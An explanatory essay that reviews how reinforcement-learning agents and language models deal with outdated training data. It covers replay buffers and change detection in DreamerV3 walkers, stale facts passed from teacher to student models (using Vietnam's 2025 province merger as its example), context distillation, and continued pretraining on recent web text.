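A walking robot's joints can take endlessly many positions, so its world model has to be a neural network rather than a table with one entry per square and move. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes the three stages of DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm with this type of world model. First, the robot acts and stores what happens in a replay buffer. Next, the world model trains on samples from the buffer. Finally, the policy, which chooses the robot's actions, trains on 15-step sequences that the world model generates.

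The policy therefore trains on synthetic data, even though the stored experience is real. The two are easy to confuse because discussions of old data in these systems are nearly always about the buffer, where the real experience is stored. The buffer matters because it determines which period the generator simulates.

Outdated information is harder to remove from a neural world model than from Dyna-Q's model. In Dyna-Q, one new observation replaces the outdated entry, but a neural world model trains on a mixture of old and new transitions, so its predictions can stay wrong long after the agent has seen the change.

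Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues demonstrated this with PlaNet and DreamerV2, two predecessors of DreamerV3, in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). A simulated arm could reach for either of two targets, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. After the arm had learned to prefer the first target, the reward for reaching that target dropped to 1, and from then on the arm practised only in a small zone around it. To adapt, the agent had to combine the new reward with what it remembered about the rest of the space, and head for the second target from anywhere outside that zone.

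Neither algorithm adapted successfully to the change. With the full buffer, DreamerV2's world model kept predicting too high a reward at the first target. When the experimenters emptied the buffer at the change and refilled it with new random episodes, the model predicted that reward correctly but no longer predicted the rewards everywhere else correctly.

A year later, *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that avoids these failures. When a new observation arrives and its neighbourhood in the buffer is full, the method deletes the oldest observation from that neighbourhood and leaves the rest of the buffer alone, much as Dyna-Q overwrites an entry. The method substantially improved adaptation in both PlaNet and DreamerV2. It needs a measure of which situations are close to each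 other. The agent learned this measure from random movement at the start of training, which might not cover enough of a more complicated environment.

In *Should Models Be Accurate?*, Saleh, Martin and colleagues (2022) asked whether the generator should try to describe the world at all. They used a small hallway in which the rewards at the far end switched between two patterns every 300 episodes. The agent moved at random and only had to predict its future reward. Planning with all its past experience made the predictions worse than no planning, because much of that experience came from the other pattern. Planning only with movements along the hallway, which never changed, improved them.

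The best results came from a generator trained to invent transitions that would reduce the agent's error on real ones after it practised on them. The generator was not trained to be accurate. Such a generator does not reproduce any past period, so the first premise of the worry about synthetic data does not apply to it. However, the hallway had only 18 squares, and the agent made no decisions.

### A simulated walker whose body changes

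In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) tested what DreamerV3 should do with its old experience after a sudden change. Yang trained an agent to control a simulated two-legged walker until its performance settled, saved the agent and its replay buffer, and then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the walker's motors. Training in many varied simulations beforehand can also prepare a policy for such changes, but this agent had trained under only one set of conditions.

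Yang compared three responses to the change, each starting from the same saved agent. The first continued training with the whole buffer. The second kept the trained networks but limited the buffer to the newest 10,000 transitions, which soon removed everything from before the change. The third kept the buffer but reset the part of the world model that predicts how the walker's state evolves. The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, over three runs of each response.

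| Change | Frames since the change | Keep all experience | Discard old experience | Restart dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 323 | 171 |
| Gravity doubled | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 459 | 441 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 278 | 183 |
| Motor strength halved | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 467 | 440 |

The walker that kept all its data did not improve between the two periods, although it collected current data throughout. It started with about 150,000 old transitions, and the 90,000 frames after the change were too few to outnumber them. Its policy therefore practised in a world model fitted mainly to a body the walker no longer had.

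Restarting the dynamics model caused a second collapse while the new one learned from scratch. By the later period, the difference in return between the walker with the restarted model and the one whose old data was discarded was small enough that it may be due to chance. Discarding old data therefore mainly gives a faster recovery. Yang attributes this to the fact that doubling gravity changes how the walker's state evolves but leaves the network's way of reading its sensors valid.

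For these comparisons, Yang triggered the second and third responses at the known moment of the change. A real robot would have to notice the change itself, so Yang also built a detector that monitors the world model's prediction error. A fixed alarm level would not work well, because the error also drifts while the agent is learning. The detector instead compares each reading with the recent past. Every 100 frames it calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which the current error exceeds the average of earlier readings, and updates a running total:

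S_new = max(0, S_old + z − 0.5).

The detector reports a change when S exceeds 8. Ordinary fluctuations cancel out or fall below the 0.5 allowance. If the error jumps to three standard deviations above its recent average and stays there, S grows by 2.5 per reading and passes 8 on the fourth reading, about 400 frames after the jump. In three runs with doubled gravity, the detector responded between 200 and 1,000 frames after the change and gave no false alarms before it. Discarding old data when the detector reported a change still raised the later return by about 203 compared with keeping all the data.

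A detector of this kind can find errors only in predictions that the agent tests. It would never respond in the shortcut maze, because the predictions along the long route remain correct after the shortcut opens.

Monitoring the average prediction error can also miss changes that the agent does encounter. Domberg and Schildbach put socks on the rear wheels of a self-driving model car on a track. The car began to slip and sometimes spin in corners, and its reward fell by about 20 percent. The average error in its predicted observations barely changed, because only the prediction of how fast the car was turning had become much worse. Their system also monitors errors in predicted reward.

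### When discarding old experience helps

Discarding old data worked less well than keeping it when the change was milder. When Yang increased gravity by half instead of doubling it, the walker that kept all its data returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the walker that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still accurate enough to be useful.

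Yang's evidence comes from only one task and only sudden changes. All the runs started from the same trained walker, so they cannot show how much the results would vary between walkers trained separately. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) ran a larger set of experiments in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using five seeds and adding changes that later reverse. The table shows the walker's average return over the 90,000 frames after the change. The last column is for a buffer designed to keep varied past experience.

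| Change | Keep all experience | Keep newest 10,000 transitions | Keep a varied selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved permanently | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled permanently | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength alternates between full and half | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Keeping only recent data works better than keeping everything when the change is permanent and large, but far worse when the motors alternate. Each condition lasted 20,000 frames, the time the walker takes to fill a buffer of 10,000 transitions. Whenever full strength returned, the buffer therefore held almost no data recorded at full strength, and the walker had to learn that condition again. The varied selection had the highest average return under all three changes, and it reduced performance less than the strict limit did when nothing changed.

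The size of the change also affects whether keeping only recent data helps. Doing so lowered the return by 154 when the motors were permanently at 60 percent strength, but raised it by 68 when they were at 50 percent. Yang and colleagues explain this by the same trade-off between outdated data and noise that set the weights on old and new timings in the delivery example.

They also tried emptying the buffer once, at the change, and letting it grow again. In separate runs with the motors permanently at half strength, this gave a return of 425, against 288 for the moving limit and 220 for keeping everything. The limit in Yang's first experiment stayed in force after the change, so some of the loss under mildly increased gravity may have come from training on a small buffer for the rest of the run rather than from losing the old data. With alternating motors, emptying the buffer once gave a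 return of 312, against 487 for keeping everything.

These results only partly carry over to other agents. On a simulated running cheetah, keeping only recent data again helped after permanent damage and hurt performance when the motors alternated. With a different learning algorithm, TD-MPC2, keeping only recent data still hurt performance when the motors alternated but made almost no difference after damage, perhaps because TD-MPC2 performed well after damage even when it kept all its data.

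Domberg and Schildbach chose to retrain their model car without any data from before the change. They argue that a car still training on data from a track with good grip might take longer to stop cornering too fast. They accept that their robots may relearn familiar conditions less efficiently, and recommend other methods where changes are cyclical or known in advance.

An agent could instead keep all its experiences and vary how often it trains on each one. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) favours the experiences that the world model has trained on least or predicts worst, which speeds up learning about anything new. Yang and colleagues tried reducing the weight of transitions that the current model predicts badly, on the theory that these are outdated. After the permanent loss of motor strength, this gave a return of 163, no better than keeping everything. A large prediction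 error can mean that a transition is outdated and should be trained on less, or that the model has yet to learn it and should train on it more.

Detecting a change also doesn't settle what to do with the old data. Yang and colleagues built a procedure that estimates from the walker's joint movements when its motors changed and by how much. It recommends discarding old data if the change looks large and older transitions are reliably the outdated ones. It found the permanent halving of motor strength within one episode in all five runs, but recommended the better policy in only three. Across 24 runs with various changes, it was right in 19. It also analyses each run after the end, when the data show whether the old conditions came back, information that a robot would not have when deciding what to delete in the middle of a run.

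## Language models that learn facts from older models

Yang's walker could drop its outdated experience because its buffer stored transitions in the order they happened. A language model has no such record, because training combines documents from many years into one set of weights that doesn't reliably indicate when each fact was written down. If the model then generates training data for another model, current and outdated facts will appear together without dates.

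Bình Dương was a province of Vietnam until 1 July 2025, when it became part of Ho Chi Minh City in a reform that cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34. Suppose a teacher model trained before the reform writes training data for a newer student model. The student may place Bình Dương addresses in the old province, depending on what the two models know and how the student learns from the teacher.

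### Published and measured cutoffs

Many developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model. Anthropic lists June 2026 for its Claude models Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. But *How stale is your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) found published cutoffs for only 10 of 20 models in September 2026.

A model may know little about the months just before its published cutoff date, because text about an event keeps appearing for years. Training data collected in July, for example, contain little about June. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) points out that web collections hold more recent documents than old ones, partly because people update old pages. But when a fact has just changed, there is usually more text about the old fact than the new one. A model whose data end in December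 2025 was trained on six months of text about the enlarged Ho Chi Minh City and many years of text about Bình Dương as a separate province.

Undated documents also contradict one another. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of the basketball player LeBron James, who plays for the Cavaliers in some documents and for the Lakers in others. A model trained on both without dates may have low confidence in either team.

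Researchers therefore measure a model's cutoff from its behaviour. *Dated Data* (2024) tests how well a model predicts versions of the same texts from different months, and takes the month whose versions it predicts best as the effective cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies this method to five more models. It also asks small open models about 18 recurring facts, each phrased three ways, and finds that the answers do not consistently match one year.

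Another method is to ask about dated events and see when accuracy falls. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions about Chinese and American financial facts, with 200 questions for each month. They fitted each model's accuracy with a curve that starts high, declines steadily and then stays low. The last column of the table gives the month when the decline ended.

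| Model | Published knowledge cutoff | End of measured decline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |

The agreement for the first three models is less reassuring than it looks, because a decline can start long before it ends. Haiku 5.5 began to lose accuracy in October 2025, eight months before its published cutoff. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the table's date for Haiku 4.5 marks the end of its reliable knowledge, and its training data continue for another five months, to July 2025. Google's date for Gemini doesn't apply to some domains, where Google warns that the model's knowledge stops in January 2025.

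The two OpenAI models had learned financial facts from after their published cutoff dates. This result is firm for Astra but less certain for Sol. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, only 38.5 percent of the estimates for Sol fell within a month of June. Astra's decline ended in May for questions about market movements and in July for questions about economic policy.

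Claude Opus 5 seems to know less than its published cutoff implies. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, quizzed Claude and GPT models on daily events from Wikipedia. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Opus 5, but the model appeared to know no more than earlier Claude models with a January 2026 cutoff. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. Shankar suspects that Opus 5 and several earlier models share one large training run that ended around December 2025, followed by later stages of training. These are one blogger's estimates, but they show how a recent cutoff date could apply to only a small final part of a model's training.

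Developers can't rely on a teacher model to report its own training cutoff. gpt-oss-120b, which wrote NVIDIA's Python solutions, gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the date that *LLMLagBench* measured. It also declined to answer only 32 percent of questions about events after the measured date. If a developer asks such a teacher about events after its cutoff, it will usually answer, and the answer will go into the dataset.

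### Old and new answers in one model

A model that has learned a new fact may still give the old one. The first attempts to fix this put dates into the training text. Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of Google's T5 model on news articles from 2010 to 2018. They trained one model on all the articles without dates, nine on a single year each, and one on all the articles with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text.

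They then tested the models on statements with a gap to fill, such as the name of Cristiano Ronaldo's club, where the right answer depends on the year. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures word overlap with the correct answer, the undated model scored 28.1, and the nine yearly models and the model with year labels did modestly better, at 28.5 and 29.6. For 2019 and 2020, which none of the training articles covered, the scores were 19.8, 21.8 and 22.2 respectively. The undated model was weakest on facts that stayed true for less than five years, and it often named whoever had been most prominent over the whole period.

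Three years later, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tried to change which year a trained model's answers reflect. They collected 20,148 questions that each had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. The answers from Meta's Llama 2, whose training data ran to September 2022, best matched the correct answers for 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 on the same kind of scale when measured against the answers for 2022.

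Adding "as of year 2022" to the question, together with a few examples, raised the score to 27.4. Further training on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers raised it to 27.9, even though neither these questions nor the test questions mentioned a year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages from those used in training, and Zhao and colleagues had chosen training questions that the model could already answer correctly at least some of the time. So the training seems to have taught the model few new facts and mostly changed which of its existing answers it gave.

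In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) found that most current models still tend to give the old answer. They asked 67 models which province various old Vietnamese addresses belong to. At least 20 models had learned about the 2025 reorganisation, in the sense that they named the new province for at least half the addresses when the question mentioned it. Without that reminder, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11 percent of addresses. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52 percent. When the only addition to the question was a date after the reorganisation, six models reached 100 percent.

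Because an old address may lead to an old answer, Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their current names. Opus 5.5 then usually put the new province first, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still gave the old province for 82 percent of the names that already existed before the reform. Phan and Nguyen suggest that older text dominates the training data, but did not measure this.

The preference for old answers may be weaker for facts that change one at a time. Phan and Nguyen report that Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on changes of office-holder. In 4 to 10 percent of the changes they kept for analysis, the models rated the earlier holder as more probable even though they had learned the later one. Putting a date before the question corrected most of these errors.

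The position of the date in the prompt also affects the generated data. Developers often put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every question. When Phan and Nguyen did this with 12 models with reasoning switched off, 10 of them still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses. Putting the date in the question worked better. A teacher with a 2026 cutoff can therefore fill a dataset with provinces as they were in 2024, so the first premise of the worry about synthetic data can hold even when the teacher's published cutoff is later than the change.

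### From teacher to student

An old address can reach the student in three ways, and they differ in what the student learns to imitate.

In the simplest case, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it as it would on any other document. Suppose the student's recorded data contain 60 passages that place an address in Ho Chi Minh City, its current location, and 40 that place it in Bình Dương, its old one. If the student learns these proportions, it will usually give the current answer. Adding 100 passages generated by an older teacher that place the address in Bình Dương raises the count for the old answer to 140. Since models tend to give the most probable answer, the student may then switch entirely to the old one. In Le's experiment with invented people who moved between cities, outdated facts did pass from teacher to student in this way.

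The teacher can also answer a list of questions, and the student learns to reproduce the answers. This probably has more effect per word, because the student practises on the kind of question users will ask. It may also affect the student's answers about facts not covered by the list. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 on answers that were correct in 2010, and it then scored up to 2.8 times as high as the original model on other questions about that year. Training on Natural Questions, a general collection with no instructions about time, shifted the model's answers towards 2017, perhaps because the collection draws on information from around then. Neither set of answers came from a teacher model, but if 5,000 old answers can change which year a model's answers reflect by default, an old teacher's answers might do the same.

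Finally, in on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores them token by token. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token based on what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method works well for multi-step reasoning because the teacher's scores address the student's own mistakes. Developers use it in training models such as Gemini and Qwen.

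### Teachers with extra facts or extra skills

In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (October 2026), Tang and Yang tested what a student model learns when a teacher model scores its attempts. They needed facts that a student could know only by memorising them, so they filled 25 tables with random digits. Each table gives a result for every pair of digits. The skill was to combine these results in the right order, either in a chain, where each step uses the previous result, or in a branching calculation, where the model has to finish two separate parts before combining them.

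The student had learned 20 of the tables and could calculate chains. Tang and Yang further trained copies of it to act as teachers. One learned the five missing tables, another learned branching calculations, and a third learned both. An unchanged copy served as a control. Tang and Yang ran the experiment with four base models of up to 7 billion parameters.

The students learned the skill well but hardly any of the facts. Students of the teacher that could do branching calculations solved 79 percent of them in arrangements that neither teacher nor student had trained on, compared with 0.7 percent for students of the unchanged copy. The teacher with the extra tables answered every question about them correctly, but its students averaged 13 percent on single look-ups and 0.5 percent on chains of look-ups. Students of the teacher with both advantages showed the same pattern.

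Tang and Yang then tested two possible reasons for the failure. Either the student needed to see text written by the teacher, or the problem was the way training measured the distance between the two models. Write P_S(y) for the student's probability of a next token y and P_T(y) for the teacher's. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence,

Σ P_S(y) log [P_S(y) / P_T(y)],

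which weights each disagreement by how likely the student is to produce that token. Forward KL,

Σ P_T(y) log [P_T(y) / P_S(y)],

weights it by how likely the teacher is to produce it. If the student has never learned a fact, it gives the right answer almost no probability, so in reverse KL the missing answer carries almost no weight.

| Who writes the text | Distance measure | New facts recalled, Qwen3-4B (%) | New facts recalled, Gemma-2-2B (%) |
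|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 11 | 33 |
| Student | Forward KL | 54 | 94 |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54 | 93 |

How well the student learned facts depended mainly on the distance measure, and the source of the text hardly mattered. The paper's title is therefore a little too broad, since scoring a student's own attempts does teach facts if the measure is forward KL. A mixed measure called ToDi did even better with Qwen3-4B, reaching 64 percent. Tang and Yang also mention work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) in which a student learned facts from its own attempts, with a teacher that had access to the additional information.

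The result for reverse KL also held outside the random tables. Tang and Yang trained a teacher on 809 questions about facts from 2026, and it then answered 85 percent of them correctly. The student answered 11 percent correctly before distillation and 10 percent after. With a teacher trained on competition mathematics, the student's score on problems it had not seen rose from 17 to 24 percent.

### When the student is newer than its teacher

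Tang and Yang's experiment does not show that on-policy distillation protects a student from outdated facts, because their student lacked the facts that the teacher had. A new student with an old teacher has usually learned both the old fact and the new one, as the Vietnamese test shows, so the teacher would only have to make it prefer the old one.

The formulas suggest what might happen when there are only two possible answers and the teacher gives its own answer a probability of 0.99. A model computes a raw score for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each measure pushes up the student's score for the teacher's answer at the start of training, given as the size of the derivative of the loss with respect to that score.

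| What the student knows | Student's probability for the teacher's answer | Push under reverse KL | Push under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has never learned the teacher's fact | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| It prefers a newer fact but remembers the old one | 0.30 | 1.14 | 0.69 |

In the first row, reverse KL pushes about 86 times less than forward KL, which fits the finding that missing facts hardly pass on. In the second row, it pushes harder than forward KL because the student often produces "Ho Chi Minh City", an answer to which the old teacher assigns a very low probability, and reverse KL penalises this mismatch. The old answer is already available to replace it. A teacher might therefore bring back an outdated fact quite easily, even if it can barely add a missing one.

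This is a calculation, not an experimental finding. Tang and Yang made each teacher from a copy of the student, so no teacher's knowledge was older than its student's. Le measured outdated facts, but varied the speed of change and the share of fresh text, and the only teaching method was training on text written by earlier models. Isolating the effect of the teacher's age would require two teachers that differ only in their cutoff. Each would teach the same newer student, once by each of the three methods. The student would then be tested on facts that changed between the two cutoffs and on facts that stayed the same. The unchanged facts are needed because a student that has simply become worse at geography will also get Bình Dương wrong.

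The Vietnamese test includes one pair of related models: Kimi K3, which had learned about the reform, and a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from it. The small model named the new province for at most 5 percent of addresses, whatever reminder the question contained. But there is no evidence that its training data mentioned Vietnam. If it did, Kimi K3 may well have given the old province in that data, as it did for most questions without a date.

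### Reasoning and style age more slowly

A common reply is that developers mostly use synthetic data to teach reasoning and style, which go out of date slowly. A teacher model from 2023 could probably teach the same algebra as a newer one. Tang and Yang's results support this reply for mathematics. After their student model trained on competition problems with the mathematics teacher, its recall of facts from 2026 barely changed, falling from 11.25 to 10.75 percent.

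However, plenty of synthetic data is full of facts about the world, including DatologyAI's rephrased web text and NVIDIA's quiz questions from Wikipedia. Reasoning examples can contain them too. An exercise about delivery costs may include a Vietnamese address, and a programming exercise may call a function that a later version of the library has removed.

Such facts expire at very different rates. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, studied questions from real web searches that people had identified as time-dependent. Between 2018 and 2021, 48 percent of the answers changed, though the rate would be lower for a general dataset. A model that had learned the 2018 answers got 36 percent right when scored against the 2018 answers and 17 percent when scored against the 2021 answers. Most of the facts involved last between months and decades.

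The claim about style is weaker than the one about reasoning. The year a model answers from is itself a habit, and Zhao and colleagues changed it with a few thousand short answers. A student that copies a teacher's way of answering could pick up this habit along with the tone, and then give old answers to questions the teacher never saw. How often this happens with real teachers is unknown, but a developer can't rule it out just by calling a dataset stylistic.

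Sorting a teacher's examples by how long their content is likely to stay true would be more useful. Zhang and Choi trained a small model to predict this, and for 65 percent of time-dependent facts its estimate was within three years of the actual duration. They used it to lower a model's confidence in answers that were probably out of date. A developer could run a similar predictor over a teacher's output, keep the examples that are likely to stay true, such as algebra, and check those that may have changed, such as addresses, against a current source.

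## Generated text used to bring language models up to date

Developers can use a current source to check a teacher model's answers, but they can also give the teacher that source before it writes them. Suppose a model whose training data end in 2024 is given the official notice that Bình Dương has become part of Ho Chi Minh City. It can then write hundreds of questions and answers about the new boundaries for a student model to train on. The teacher's own training data still end in 2024, but the worry that its synthetic data will be outdated doesn't apply to the facts in the notice.

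The developer could also train the student on the notice itself. But a notice may state each fact only once, and models usually learn a fact more reliably from many different wordings. Generated questions are also closer to what users will ask.

### Context distillation

In context distillation, the teacher has a document in its prompt and the student does not, and the student learns to answer as if it had read the document. *RoDeL* (2026) sets out the standard procedure:

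1. A question-writing model reads the document d and produces a list of questions about it.
2. The teacher answers each question q with d in its prompt.
3. The student receives the same question without d. Training moves its probability for each successive token of the answer towards the teacher's.
4. After training, the student answers users' questions without seeing the document.

Teacher and student usually start as the same model, as *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) points out, so the teacher's only advantage is the document. Training minimises the distance

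KL[ P(y | d, q) ‖ P_new(y | q) ],

where P is the original model, P_new is the student and y is the answer. If the model already knew what the document says about q, the two distributions are close and little changes. If it didn't, the gap is large and the student has something to learn. This is the forward KL divergence, which also passed on facts best in most of Tang and Yang's comparisons.

Their finding that students learn few facts when a teacher scores the students' own attempts seems to hold here too. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared the two approaches on two sets of documents and found that training on the student's own attempts was consistently weaker. It was least efficient on documents with the most information that the student could not have guessed. A better-informed teacher can partly make up for this. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), students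 that learned from their own attempts reached 75 percent accuracy when the teacher had only the article and 89 percent when it also had a worked answer.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested a version that needs no generated questions. Their method, DiSC, cuts a document at several points. The teacher predicts the sentence after each cut from everything before it, and the student learns to make the same predictions without the earlier text. They trained four models on 5,000 invented news passages in which facts about known people and organisations change, then tested them on multiple-choice questions that included the outdated fact as a wrong answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for one of the models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

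| Training | Changed facts | Following instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 81 | 50 |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 41 | 66 | 24 |
| Ordinary training, limited to protect skills | 36 | 77 | 45 |
| Context distillation on generated continuations | 32 | 79 | 49 |
| DiSC | 44 | 78 | 44 |

Ordinary training taught the model many of the changes but damaged skills it had learned late in its original training. Both forms of context distillation largely avoided this damage. The version that uses generated text taught all four models fewer of the changes than DiSC did, so generating more text is not always better. Even with DiSC, the model got more than half the questions wrong. The same method reached 82 percent on biomedical questions, but the model had started at 70 percent on those.

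Context distillation preserves skills because the student imitates the original model wherever the document makes no difference. For the same reason, it should also preserve outdated facts that no document corrects. A student trained on the notice about Bình Dương will still list addresses under the other abolished provinces, unless the notice covers them too.

### Invented events from 2030 to 2035

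Real news is hard to use for testing these methods because newer models soon learn it in ordinary training. Some researchers therefore test with false facts, such as that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, but these contradict many other things a model knows. For example, it's then unclear what the model should say about British teams in the European football championship.

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, invented future events. They took records of past elections, sporting events, disasters, economic crises and newly founded cities from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompted language models to produce future events with the same structure. They kept details that were already settled, such as the venue of a scheduled tournament. Human reviewers then checked that each event made sense by itself (a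 typhoon's severity has to match its wind speed) and was consistent with the others (no two disasters can share a place and time), and edited about 35 percent of the entries. The result covers 41 groups of connected events between 2030 and 2035.

Zheng and colleagues used the same material for training. In their method, Synapse, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes news articles of about 1,000 words from facts about an event. A checking step then compares the articles with those facts and rewrites them where necessary. The student model trains first on the articles, then on pairs of answers to the same question, one to prefer and one to avoid. The answer to avoid may be a made-up answer, a needless refusal or, where a fact has changed, the old answer. Other pairs teach the student to decline questions it lacks the information to answer.

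One study used 210 articles and about 28,000 answer pairs to insert 542 facts into three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It compared Synapse with methods that put the facts into the prompt.

| Model | Facts in the prompt (% correct) | Synapse (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 58 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 79 |

Simpler training on the generated questions and preferred answers scored only 12 percent, so Synapse's success depends on how the student trains as well as on the text. Methods that put the facts in the prompt did better than Synapse on questions about single facts, answering 91 percent correctly. Synapse often got exact numbers wrong, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Its largest advantage was on questions about an event's consequences, of which the prompt-based methods answered 33 percent correctly.

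That advantage should be interpreted cautiously because the database of invented events does not contain these consequences. The correct answers rest on general beliefs about how, say, a disaster affects economic activity. The training examples about consequences come from GPT-4.1, which learned such patterns from past events. If a real disaster in 2032 had unusual effects, a student trained this way could learn the right date and location but an outdated account of what followed.

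### A model trained on text from before 1931

*AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current language models can construct training data for other models. In one of its tasks, the gap between the model being trained and the present is much wider. The aim is to teach Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, about later people and events. The test has 1,000 questions, 100 for each decade from the 1930s to the 2020s, and Wikipedia summaries contain the answers.

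A current model, acting as an agent, turns the summaries into examples that each contain a passage, a question and an answer. The training method is fixed. Given the passage and question, a frozen copy of Talkie assigns probabilities to each token of the prepared answer, and a second copy is trained to match those probabilities without the passage. The agent then receives the new test score and can revise its dataset, for up to 20 rounds. Seven models each made three attempts as the agent.

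| Who built the dataset | Facts after 1930 (%) | Facts before 1931 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.1 | 47.8 |
| Human-designed rules | 48.4 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (lowest average) | 48.4 | 49.4 |
| Kimi-3 (highest average) | 60.6 | 48.7 |

In its most successful attempt, Kimi-3 switched from up to ten different questions per passage to five selected questions plus paraphrases of them. The score rose from 58.9 to 61.5, and later revisions brought it to 62.4, though Yuan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of each change. The scores are somewhat inflated because each agent's best round was chosen by its score on the same questions that guided its revisions.

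A teacher model from 1930 can pass on facts about the 2020s when a document supplies them. But Talkie did not do all the work, since the agents were current models and could use another recent model, Qwen3-4B, to write questions and answers in bulk. The task also mostly adds facts that Talkie never had. Facts about a person who became famous in 1970 rarely contradict anything in a book from 1925, so success on this task doesn't show that the method can replace an old answer with a new one.

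### Continued training on recent web text

A developer can also continue training an existing model on newly collected web pages instead of generated text. The usual concern is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new material damages the model's older knowledge. Developers usually address this with replay, which mixes old training data into the new.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, ran over 150 experiments on updating language models, using 114 monthly collections of web text from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained each model on the earliest month, then on the others one at a time. For comparison, they trained a new model from scratch for about every two years of data, using all the text collected up to that point. The updated models nearly matched the retrained ones on general web text, with 2.6 times less computation, when each month's training was split evenly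 between new and old text and the learning rate fell over the years.

The best amount of replay depended on the subject. The table shows results for 3-billion-parameter models without the shrinking steps. Each figure is the model's prediction error compared with that of a model trained from scratch on all the months, so lower is better. All columns except the first show performance on text from about the same time as the latest training data.

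| Share of new text each month | Web, older months | Web, current month | Stack Overflow | PyTorch manual | Mathematics questions | NumPy manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.045 | −0.002 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Half | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.008 | 0.038 |
| Equal shares for every month so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.087 | 0.119 | −0.025 | 0.038 |

Replay greatly reduced forgetting of old web pages and helped with mathematics and NumPy, a programming library from 1995. But it made predictions worse for programming questions on Stack Overflow and for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. The bottom row follows the same policy as the delivery company when it keeps all its data. By the last month, new text makes up less than 1 percent of the mixture.

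Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, found less forgetting without adding any replay. They continued training six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models on questions from another benchmark, which were generated from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the cutoff and 0.027 for earlier events. Five of the six models improved in each case. Each model's average score on thirteen general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original average.

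The new collections contained a good deal of hidden replay. Only about 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses were new, and the rest were pages that had already appeared in earlier collections, though some of those pages had changed. Öncel and colleagues regard this as realistic, since any new collection of web pages will contain many old ones.

Models also lost many correct answers, which the averages don't show. OLMo2 7B, for example, went from wrong to right on 26 percent of true-or-false questions about events before its cutoff, and from right to wrong on 9 percent. Across 191 pairs of measurements, models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, which are common with true-or-false questions. Larger learning steps increased both gains and losses, and intermediate ones gave the best balance.

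### Replay and facts that have expired

Old training data cover algebra, grammar and the history of Rome, but they also include thousands of pages that describe Bình Dương as a province, which it no longer is. Replay, which trains the model on old data again, reinforces all of this material. Some forgetting helps when a fact is out of date, but a single measure of how well a model remembers old text counts it as a failure, just like forgetting a fact that is still true.

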